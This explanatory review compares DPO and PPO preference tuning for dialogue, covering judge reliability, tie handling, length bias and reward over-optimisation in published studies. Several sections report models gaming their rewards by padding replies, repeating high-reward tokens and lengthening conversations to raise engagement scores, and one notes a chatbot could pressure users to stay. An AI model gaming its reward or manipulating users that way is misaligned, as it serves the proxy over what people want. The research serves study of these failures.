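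GPT-4 narrowly preferred PPO with the simple prompt and preferred DPO with the concise one. The simple prompt matched individual raters slightly more often, 70% of the time against 67%, but it picked a different overall winner than people did because its disagreements mostly favored PPO. The percentages imply that, in about 20.5% of all judgments, GPT-4 chose PPO when the person chose DPO, while the reverse happened in only 9.5%. With the concise prompt, the two kinds of disagreement were about 18.5% and 14.5%, so they mostly cancelled out.

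With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues used a prompt that asked for concision for their main results. With that prompt, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures at temperature 0 were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

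### A dialogue test without a working PPO model

The same paper's dialogue experiment doesn't include a PPO model that worked, although the paper is often taken as evidence that DPO beats PPO in dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, but couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it do better than Pythia-2.8B, which had no preference tuning.

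"Direct Preference Optimization" used "best of 128" in place of PPO in its dialogue comparison. A supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model wrote 128 replies to each message, and a learned reward model picked the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 then compared each method's replies with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. DPO did as well as best of 128 or better when each used its best sampling temperature.

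Rafailov and colleagues call best of 128 a rough proxy for PPO because both pursue the same reward and the two had performed similarly on summaries. The proxy could underestimate or overestimate PPO. Best of 128 can only choose among replies that the SFT model already writes. If that model writes one kind of excellent reply once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 128 will contain one only 12% of the time, whereas PPO could learn to write such replies routinely. On the other hand, picking the best of a batch involves no critic and no unstable updates, so it can't fail in the ways that PPO often does. The result shows that DPO can match a compute-heavy search with a reward model, which is impressive for a method that writes one reply at a time. It is weak evidence of how a well-tuned PPO model would have done. Direct tests on these dialogues came in 2024, and their results conflict.

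In the DPO paper's human study, people judged only summaries. GPT-4 judged the dialogue replies, and it was asked which one was more helpful. The appendix includes a case where GPT-4 was plainly wrong. A user asked for 7 plus 2, and the DPO model gave the right answer but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's reply, "11", calling it direct and accurate.

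Another example shows that a reply can be judged more helpful without sounding more natural. When a user asked for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement, the dataset's reply asked what points the user wanted to make. The DPO model wrote a brief history, then asked question after question until it reached the length limit. GPT-4 preferred the DPO reply for its detail, but someone judging which reply sounded more human might well have chosen the dataset's.

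### Judging replies by ear

*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing conversation. Its goal was to produce replies that suit a voice assistant, so annotators listened to them without seeing the text.

Annotators rated GPT-4's answers to 80 questions, once as text and once as speech, on a scale from 0 to 2. Helpfulness scored 1.95 in both formats, but the score for length fell from 1.70 for text to 1.44 for speech, mostly because the spoken replies seemed too long. So a method whose replies people prefer in writing because they are longer might lose that advantage when people hear them.

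The researchers then collected just over 20,000 preference pairs from annotators who had to hear both replies in full before choosing. They used these pairs to train models directly with DPO and to train reward models for PPO, starting from two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Falcon and OLMo. In the final test, people compared 60 pairs of replies for each starting model, using the best version of each method. These versions all had a few example replies in their prompts. People preferred DPO slightly more often on OLMo, and the two methods tied exactly on Falcon.

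Sixty pairs are too few to reliably detect a modest preference. Even with no ties, one method would have to win 39 to 21 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and tied pairs weaken the test further. If people preferred one method 60% of the time, a test of this size would miss that preference about three times in four. The tie on Falcon is therefore compatible with a real preference in either direction, though probably not a very large one.

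PPO also needed more manual checking to reach that result. For DPO, Cho and colleagues could keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. When they chose PPO's by highest reward or lowest loss, they sometimes got a model that wrote degenerate text or stuck to one pattern of reply, so they also read sample replies and looked at the KL divergence from the reference model. This probably made PPO look better in the comparison, since the researchers had already rejected its worst versions by hand. They tried several settings for both methods but warn that others might have changed the result.

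Their figures also show that a learned reward can track people's preferences only loosely. They trained a separate reward model on the spoken preferences and kept it out of PPO training. This model scored DPO with example replies higher than example replies alone, by 0.27 on OLMo and 0.56 on Falcon. Listeners also preferred the DPO versions, but their preference was stronger on OLMo (19.2 percentage points) than on Falcon (10 points).

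### GPT-4 as the judge, and its taste for length

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) compares the two methods on Chinese chat models of two sizes. A reward model scored PPO's replies and also helped to select DPO's training pairs. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 683 questions from 1 to 10:

| Model | Score, 6B | Tokens per reply, 6B | Score, 32B | Tokens per reply, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.58 | 255 | 6.37 | 306 |
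| DPO | 4.80 | 428 | 6.68 | 411 |
| PPO | 4.90 | 237 | 6.75 | 380 |

PPO is ahead by a tenth of a point or less. GPT-4 tends to give longer replies higher scores, which should have helped DPO, especially at the smaller size, where its replies were almost twice as long as PPO's. So PPO's lead doesn't come from longer replies. In role-play, the category closest to conversation, DPO scored higher at both sizes (8.17 against 7.96 for the larger model), but that lead is harder to trust because it could come from the length of its replies.

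The researchers' human evaluation compared only PPO with the SFT model, leaving out DPO because PPO did better on these scores. PPO's lead was just 0.07 on a ten-point scale, which was a weak reason to exclude DPO.

PPO did worse in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), where GPT-4-Turbo compared each method's outputs with the reference model's. Every method that trained on fresh replies, except PPO, levelled off at a higher win rate than offline DPO. This fits the wider pattern in which training on fresh replies usually helps, but PPO often benefits little from it.

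### What choices, rankings and ratings can show

A pairwise choice shows which of two replies a judge prefers, but not whether either is good. In Cho and colleagues' study, one test request was for help avoiding credit card debt. The DPO-tuned Falcon replied that it could offer some tips and asked whether the user wanted to know more. That reply was natural, but it lost to a GPT-4 reply that gave three tips. A win rate measures naturalness only if the judge was asked about naturalness, and even then the more natural reply might win although both were stilted.

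Rankings also don't show how much better one reply is than another. Three replies that deserve 4.8, 4.7 and 1.5 out of 5 get the same ranks as three that deserve 3, 2 and 1. Averaging ranks over many contexts shows how consistently one method comes first, but not how much better it is.

Unlike rankings, ratings show how good each method's replies are. Yoshida and colleagues' rater put DPO first on average, but the average naturalness ratings were below the midpoint of the scale for every method. However, raters use scales differently, and many give nearly everything the same score. In an extreme case from *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, a model judge and people gave identical scores to 86.7% of one system's replies, but their kappa was only 0.19. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If two judges each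 gave top marks to 27 of 30 replies at random, they would agree about 82% of the time, so 86.7% would be only a small improvement. When nearly every reply gets top marks, ratings can't distinguish two good methods, but a forced choice between their replies still might.

#### Ties

How a study handles ties can change a win rate more than the choice of method does. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*'s human comparison, PPO beat the SFT model in 30% of cases, lost in 15% and tied in 55%, because the researchers had told annotators to be generous with ties. PPO's win rate is 30% if ties count as failures, 57.5% if they count as half, 67% if they are left out and 85% if they count as wins. Rafailov and colleagues instead asked raters to say "I can't tell" only rarely. Ties then made up about 1% of judgments, but some of the remaining choices must have been close to guesses.

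*Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) compares a DPO-tuned model with GPT-4o in conversations that move between small talk and practical tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged how naturally the models made those transitions across the whole test set. The DPO model won 33.7% of cases, GPT-4o won fewer, and the rest were ties. People judged 77 dialogues on overall quality and gave the DPO model a win rate of over 70%. They may have favored it more strongly than Gemini did, but the two win rates aren't comparable because they measure different things on different numbers of dialogues.

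#### Order and number of raters

Human and automated judges may favour whichever reply comes first. Rafailov and colleagues randomised the order for GPT-4, and Cho and colleagues did so for their listeners, who couldn't return to the first reply while hearing the second. Randomising stops this bias from favouring either method, but the bias still pulls the measured preference towards 50%. If a judge took the first reply in a fifth of cases regardless of content and otherwise preferred DPO 58% of the time, the measured rate would be 56.4%. Judging each pair in both orders, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-4, reveals the bias but requires twice as many judgments.

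Having more raters per pair makes each verdict more consistent, but combining their votes also changes what the percentage means. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a variant of DPO, not PPO as the name suggests, and tests it on 1,000 prompts with five raters each, far more than any human comparison of DPO with PPO. The variant beat standard DPO on 59.4% of prompts (±3 points) with human raters and on 52.9% with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

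People may not have liked the new method any more than GPT-4.1 did. A prompt counted as a human win when at least three of the five raters preferred the new method's reply. Majority votes like this magnify small preferences, so their percentages shouldn't be compared directly with a single judge's. If each rater independently had a 55% chance of preferring the new method's reply, the majority would prefer it on 59.3% of prompts, and a 55% preference is within GPT-4.1's margin of error.

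### Can a model judge naturalness?

People often disagree about naturalness, which limits how well any model can match their judgments. In *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (2025), two annotators rated 96 generated group conversations on several qualities. Their scores correlated significantly on every quality except naturalness. The paper suggests this may be because one annotator had a background in philosophy and the other in computer engineering.

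The lowest agreement between a model judge and people comes from *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), which concerns practice consultations for medical students. The judge's naturalness scores had a correlation of 0.08 with the average human score. But the human raters barely agreed with one another either. They rated only 12 dialogues, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The result mostly shows that the human ratings were too noisy to test the judge against.

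*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work through conversation, gives a much better result. On 360 dialogues rated for naturalness on a three-point scale, the model judge agreed with people with a kappa of 0.70. The judge also ranked systems in the same order as people every time, but this test included only pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly. DPO and PPO versions of the same model may be much closer than that, so this result doesn't show that the judge could tell them apart. The judge did worse on coherence, with a kappa of 0.51.

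Model judges seem to agree less with people about everyday conversation. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compares the two on 50 samples from DailyDialog, a collection of ordinary conversations. Even after a lot of work on the prompt, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with people at only 0.34 for the intention behind a reply and 0.35 for its style. Intention and style are both part of whether a reply sounds like something a person would say at that point, though neither is quite the same as naturalness. With so few samples, the true correlations could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.6.

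Model judges do far better when the question is concrete. *NC-Bench* (2026) tests whether a chatbot makes an acceptable conversational move, such as repeating or paraphrasing itself on request. Two model judges each reached a kappa of about 0.90 with a human annotator on 60 replies. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) checks replies in spoken conversations against specific written criteria, and its best judge reached 0.87 on 1,712 judgments. Splitting naturalness into such questions would make model judges more dependable, although a reply could pass every check and still sound odd.

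In the most recent of these tests, *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of five experts on 89.3% of 140 judgments about spoken conversations. Individual experts matched one another 77% to 88% of the time, but a majority is easier to match than a single person. If the questions were yes-or-no and each expert were independently right 90% of the time, two experts would agree 82% of the time, and a sixth would match the majority of the other five 89.3% of the time. The model therefore did about as well as one more expert would have, which is very good. It read a transcript while the experts listened, so it couldn't have judged how anything sounded.

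An imperfect judge also makes a small preference harder to detect. Suppose DPO's reply is more natural in 58% of pairs, and the judge identifies the more natural reply 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. DPO's measured win rate would then be 53.2%. With a perfect judge, about 150 pairs would be enough to distinguish 58% from chance, but distinguishing 53.2% would take over 900. More pairs wouldn't correct a systematic bias, such as GPT-4's preference for longer summaries. Detecting such a bias requires human verdicts on some of the same pairs.

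## When does a higher reward make replies worse?

A higher reward makes replies worse when tuning pushes a model towards replies that its reward model scores too highly, which researchers call over-optimisation. This happens with DPO as well as with PPO, which trains on the reward model's scores. With either method, the training figures can keep improving after the replies have started to get worse.

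### How the score and the quality come apart

Suppose the replies in a reward model's training data run from 10 to 100 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they contain more information. The reward model may learn that longer is better, which is a fair guide within that range. Tuning then makes long replies more probable, and the policy's replies grow to 150 words, then 300. The reward model's training data has no replies that long, so the model extends the pattern and scores them higher still. By now the extra words are padding, but the reward doesn't reflect that.

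Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate how a higher reward can make replies worse. They also mention other experiments in which tuned models did write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Random errors in the scores have a milder effect. Choosing high-scoring replies partly means choosing replies that the reward model happened to overrate. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, with noise averaging zero and $\mu$ the average quality, then

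$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}]=\mu+(\text{score}-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If half the variation in scores is noise, a reply that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. Quality then rises half as fast as the score but never falls. However, Gao and colleagues observed quality fall, which they mainly attribute to replies unlike the reward model's training data.

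### The curve of quality against drift

Measuring such a fall with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model. They then used PPO to tune a GPT-3 model against a proxy and checked its replies with the gold model. Most runs had no KL penalty.

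The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under PPO fitted the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Take the made-up values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, and let the proxy reward equal $d$, since it grew roughly in proportion to $d$ at high divergences:

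| KL divergence | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

Between a divergence of 20 and 100, the proxy reward more than doubles and the policy loses over half of its real improvement.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality held up for longer. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from tuning, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

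The KL penalty gave less protection than intended, since PPO with the penalty had no higher gold reward at any given divergence than PPO without it. The penalty only made the policy stop diverging sooner, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

They also found that PPO drifts much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling (writing several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one) for the same improvement. KL divergence, which measures this drift, is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, and this probably applies to DPO and PPO too.

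One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest replies. If the curve's constants stay the same and the distances add up, dividing the total distance into $k$ stages adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. In the example, four stages would raise the gold reward at a divergence of 100 from 0.8 to 6.3. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from their curve but didn't test it.

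#### How much drift can the data support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement satisfies

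$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all replies that would suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the logarithm is 13.3, so drifting further than that can't raise the limit on the gain. With a tenth of the data it is 11.0. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 10%.

The model treats the quality of each reply as independent, so comparing two replies gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models do generalise between similar replies, which might let them beat this limit. Even so, Aouad and colleagues' formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights the starting model's replies by their scores. PPO needs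 more drift for the same improvement, so 13.3 isn't a recommended stopping point for PPO.

### Repeated tokens in PPO

Over-optimisation can be easy to see in dialogue. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, as did the 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO by a different Xu and colleagues. The 2025 team trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B for one, two or three epochs. When the reward model overfitted or became too confident, the KL penalty stopped working and the PPO-trained model repeated tokens that earned a high reward.

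Overconfidence in the reward model weakens the penalty. The model's training loss keeps falling as the reward gaps between chosen and rejected replies widen, and doubling every gap has the same effect on PPO as halving $\beta$. Suppose a reply that repeats one phrase is a trillion times less probable under the reference model than a sensible reply. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the repetition needs a lead of $0.05\times\log 10^{12}$, or 1.38 points of reward, to become equally probable at PPO's optimum. If the reward model errs by 0.8 points in its favour, the repetition remains much less probable than the sensible reply. But if further training doubles that error to 1.6 points, the repetition becomes about 80 times as probable.

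A developer wouldn't notice the stretching from the reward model's accuracy, because doubling every gap leaves the ranking of replies unchanged.

Xu and colleagues chose the reward model from the first epoch, which picked the preferred reply in 72.1% of evaluation pairs. They also tried three KL coefficients and three learning rates, and chose the lowest of each, 0.05 and $10^{-7}$. Their account is based on observations made while tuning a baseline, so it isn't a controlled test of overconfidence. But it fits the mechanism, and Cho and colleagues likewise found that PPO checkpoints with the highest reward sometimes wrote degenerate text. The dull replies in Yoshida and colleagues' PPO runs look like a different problem, since the reward hardly rose in those runs.

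Even with these precautions, GPT-4o-mini generally preferred DPO's replies to PPO's in dialogue. Xu and colleagues take PPO's weak result as partial evidence that the Bradley–Terry model describes these preferences poorly. But a poor fit can't explain why PPO did worse than DPO, because DPO also relies on Bradley–Terry.

PPO can also collapse for reasons other than the reward model. In summarization experiments, Xu and colleagues found that PPO could collapse at low numerical precision because the critic failed to fit the rewards, so they switched PPO to full precision.

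### DPO over-optimises too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its replies can still get worse as training continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected summaries in a pair once it reaches a set margin. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and model size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

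For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak constraint did best after only a quarter of an epoch, or about 180 training steps with batches of 128. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those steps. Training beyond that point moved the model further from the reference model and made its summaries worse.

The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and showed little or none in the model with 6.9 billion parameters. This supports the theoretical argument that a loss with a fixed target gap keeps a policy closer to the reference model.

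Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fits these results when the GPT-4 win rate replaces the gold reward. Its average error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The results are therefore better evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than they are for that exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the DPO and SLiC experiments using Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues and found a similar trend, so the problem isn't limited to summaries or to Pythia.

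In DPO training, a model's loss and its accuracy at ranking preference pairs were both almost unrelated to the win rate of its summaries. This is another reason to doubt Yoshida and colleagues' method of choosing the DPO checkpoints with the lowest training loss. Earlier checkpoints might have done even better.

#### Where the probability goes

DPO never scores new replies, so the decline under DPO needs a different explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point to the weakness in the earlier three-reply examples, where a policy could minimise the DPO loss while favouring a reply that appears in no pair.

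To test whether training finds such policies, they trained a small neural network to choose paths through a tree, using DPO, IPO or SLiC and a single preference pair. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths outside that pair, though results varied a lot between DPO runs. One pair is extremely little data, but real preference datasets are also tiny compared with the number of possible replies.

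### Length as a shortcut

Length is the best-studied feature that earns a high reward without always improving a reply. Reward models readily learn to favor longer replies because length is far easier to detect than how informative a reply is.

Tuning can turn a slight preference for length into a strong one. Suppose people choose the longer of two replies 60% of the time and the policy can learn nothing else from the data. DPO fits this preference with an implicit-reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds in favour of the longer reply must rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that wrote long and short replies equally often before tuning would then write long ones 98% of the time. This amplification isn't unique to DPO, because PPO has the same optimum if its reward model learned the same preference.

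Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier study by Park and colleagues in which DPO's replies kept getting longer throughout training, although their true win rate stopped improving after a point. They then measured how much of the implicit reward depends on length by fitting

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon$$

to replies written by each tuned model, where $|y|$ is the length of the reply, $\gamma$ is a fitted constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length doesn't explain. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. It also explained more when the KL constraint was tight. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest features first. If so, raising $\beta$ reduces drift without removing the bias towards length.

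#### Judges that reward detail

A judge with the same bias can hide the problem. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether there are special brushes for cats. PPO's 50-word answer describes soft and firm brushes and recommends a finger brush for tangles. The competing answer, from a model trained with the team's own method, is about 130 words long and includes the advice that a comb or slicker "works on a cat's fur from behind". GPT-4o-mini, the judge, chose the longer answer for its detail.

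The wording of the judge's instructions affects these results. For dialogue, GPT-4o-mini had to choose the more helpful response. When comparing summaries, Xu and colleagues told it to prefer the shorter one if it kept the main idea. In one example, PPO's summary copied three sentences from the post almost word for word and lost to a one-sentence summary.

#### What remains after correcting for length

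Researchers can correct for length during training or evaluation. Rafailov and colleagues did so during training, using a version of DPO that penalises length on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its win rate was higher once they accounted for length, but it did worse than standard DPO when the KL divergence was low. It also over-optimised, perhaps more than standard DPO. So length isn't the only shortcut, and penalising it may lead a model to exploit others.

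Length-controlled win rates correct for length during evaluation by estimating what a judge would prefer if the replies were equally long. Xu and colleagues report them on AlpacaEval 2.0 for eight tuning methods, most of them DPO variants, each compared with the SFT model. The correction changed the win rate by less than 2.5 percentage points for seven of the methods. For the eighth, it raised the win rate from 53.9% to 75.9%.

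Longer answers therefore can't account for most of these gains. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, offline DPO also nearly doubled the starting model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score.

Gains over an untuned model can remain after correcting for reply length, even if the gap between DPO and PPO doesn't. Ahmadian and colleagues did not correct their win rates for length, and DPO's replies were about six times as long as PPO's in their comparison.

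### Can replies stay natural under strong reward pressure?

Recent dialogue systems usually optimize for reward with GRPO instead of PPO, but GRPO can reduce accuracy far more when the reward model is noisy. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of training a dialogue assistant with a noisy reward model. Accuracy averaged 86.3% for the baseline model, 85.2% after PPO and 28.8% after GRPO.

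GRPO's rescaling of scores may be part of the reason. It subtracts the group's average from each reply's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four replies that score 8, 6.5, 3.5 and 2 get advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Four that score 5.02, 5.01, 4.99 and 4.98 get the same advantages, though differences that small could be noise. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division, reached 56.4%, which is much better than GRPO but still far below PPO, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

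Two dialogue systems from 2026 used GRPO with more success. Both studies measure how other qualities change as the reward rises, though neither compares DPO with PPO.

#### Keeping a player talking

Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, trained characters for an online game to hold a player's interest. A language model trained on real players' conversations acted as the player. After each reply, this simulated player gave a probability of ending the conversation, and the reward was 1 minus an adjusted version of that probability. It became stricter as training went on.

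Peng and colleagues mention that a model could game such a reward by repeating pointless questions or trying to pressure the user into staying. Their version of GRPO, AT-GRPO, addresses the related problem of replies that please the player now but do little for the rest of the conversation. It gives 30% of the weight to the immediate reward and 70% to the rewards in sampled continuations, which run about five turns ahead early in a conversation and fewer later.

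In one example, a player wished the world would blow up tomorrow. Standard GRPO's joke about watching the fireworks carried a lower risk of ending the conversation (0.14) than AT-GRPO's sympathetic reply (0.22). But the joking character later pretended to know where the player worked and couldn't give the address, and the player left.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B on the game dialogues:

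| Measurement | Before GRPO | GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward per conversation | 2.52 | 2.56 | 3.12 |
| Exchanges with the simulated player | 3.91 | 4.11 | 5.23 |
| Perplexity | 18.87 | 18.49 | 18.25 |
| Diversity of word pairs | 0.920 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| Exchanges with people | 4.53 | 4.60 | 4.95 |
| Engagingness rated by GPT-5, 1–4 | 3.70 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| Engagingness rated by people, 1–4 | 2.79 | 2.72 | 2.77 |

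AT-GRPO raised the reward by 24% without making the text less predictable or more repetitive. Human fluency ratings barely changed, from 2.99 to 3.00. The results show no sign of the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw with PPO, although 100 training steps may have been too few to produce one.

But AT-GRPO lengthened conversations by 34% with the simulated player and by only 9% with the five human experts who tested it. The experts also found it no more engaging, although GPT-5's rating went up. This looks like a mild case of a proxy improving faster than what it is meant to measure.

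Most of the extra reward came from having more turns. The average reward per exchange fell from 0.64 before training to 0.60 after AT-GRPO, so the simulated player was, if anything, slightly less keen at each turn. A reward that adds up over turns favours long conversations, much as a reward model may favour long replies.

#### Ten measures of human-likeness

In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to chat like a person on a Chinese messaging app. They split human-likeness into ten dimensions, each with its own checklist, and used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the scorer. Some failures, such as admitting to being an AI or repeating an earlier message exactly, made the whole conversation invalid. This rule blocks exact repetition without relying on a KL penalty.

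GRPO then trained the model on a reward that combined the ten scores and put extra weight on the model's weaker dimensions. The table shows the share of checks that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model passed at each stage. The first row counts only conversations that passed every item on every checklist.

| Measurement | Untuned | SFT | SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, every item | 16% | 19% | 39% |
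| Naturalness of each message | 90.8% | 92.0% | 96.4% |
| Consistency with earlier facts | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| Proactivity | 98% | 97% | 88% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the strict pass rate and made individual messages more natural, but the model took the initiative less often. Its proactivity score fell from 97% to 88%, which is unlikely to be chance with 100 conversations per model. An average over all ten dimensions would not have shown this drop. Proactivity made up only about 5% of the fixed part of the reward, while concise messages made up about 11%, so the model may have learned to be brief at the expense of asking questions or suggesting things.

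Natural messages didn't guarantee a natural conversation either. After the same training, a 9-billion-parameter model scored highest for message naturalness among the 16 systems compared, but it passed the check for consistency with earlier facts in only 49% of conversations.

Song and colleagues used the same judge and checklists for the reward and the final test. Gao and colleagues' proxy rewards also kept rising when the training reward served as the test, long after the gold reward had started to fall. The improvement to 39% could be entirely real, but no people rated the conversations, so it shows only that the model got better at scoring well with the judge used in training.
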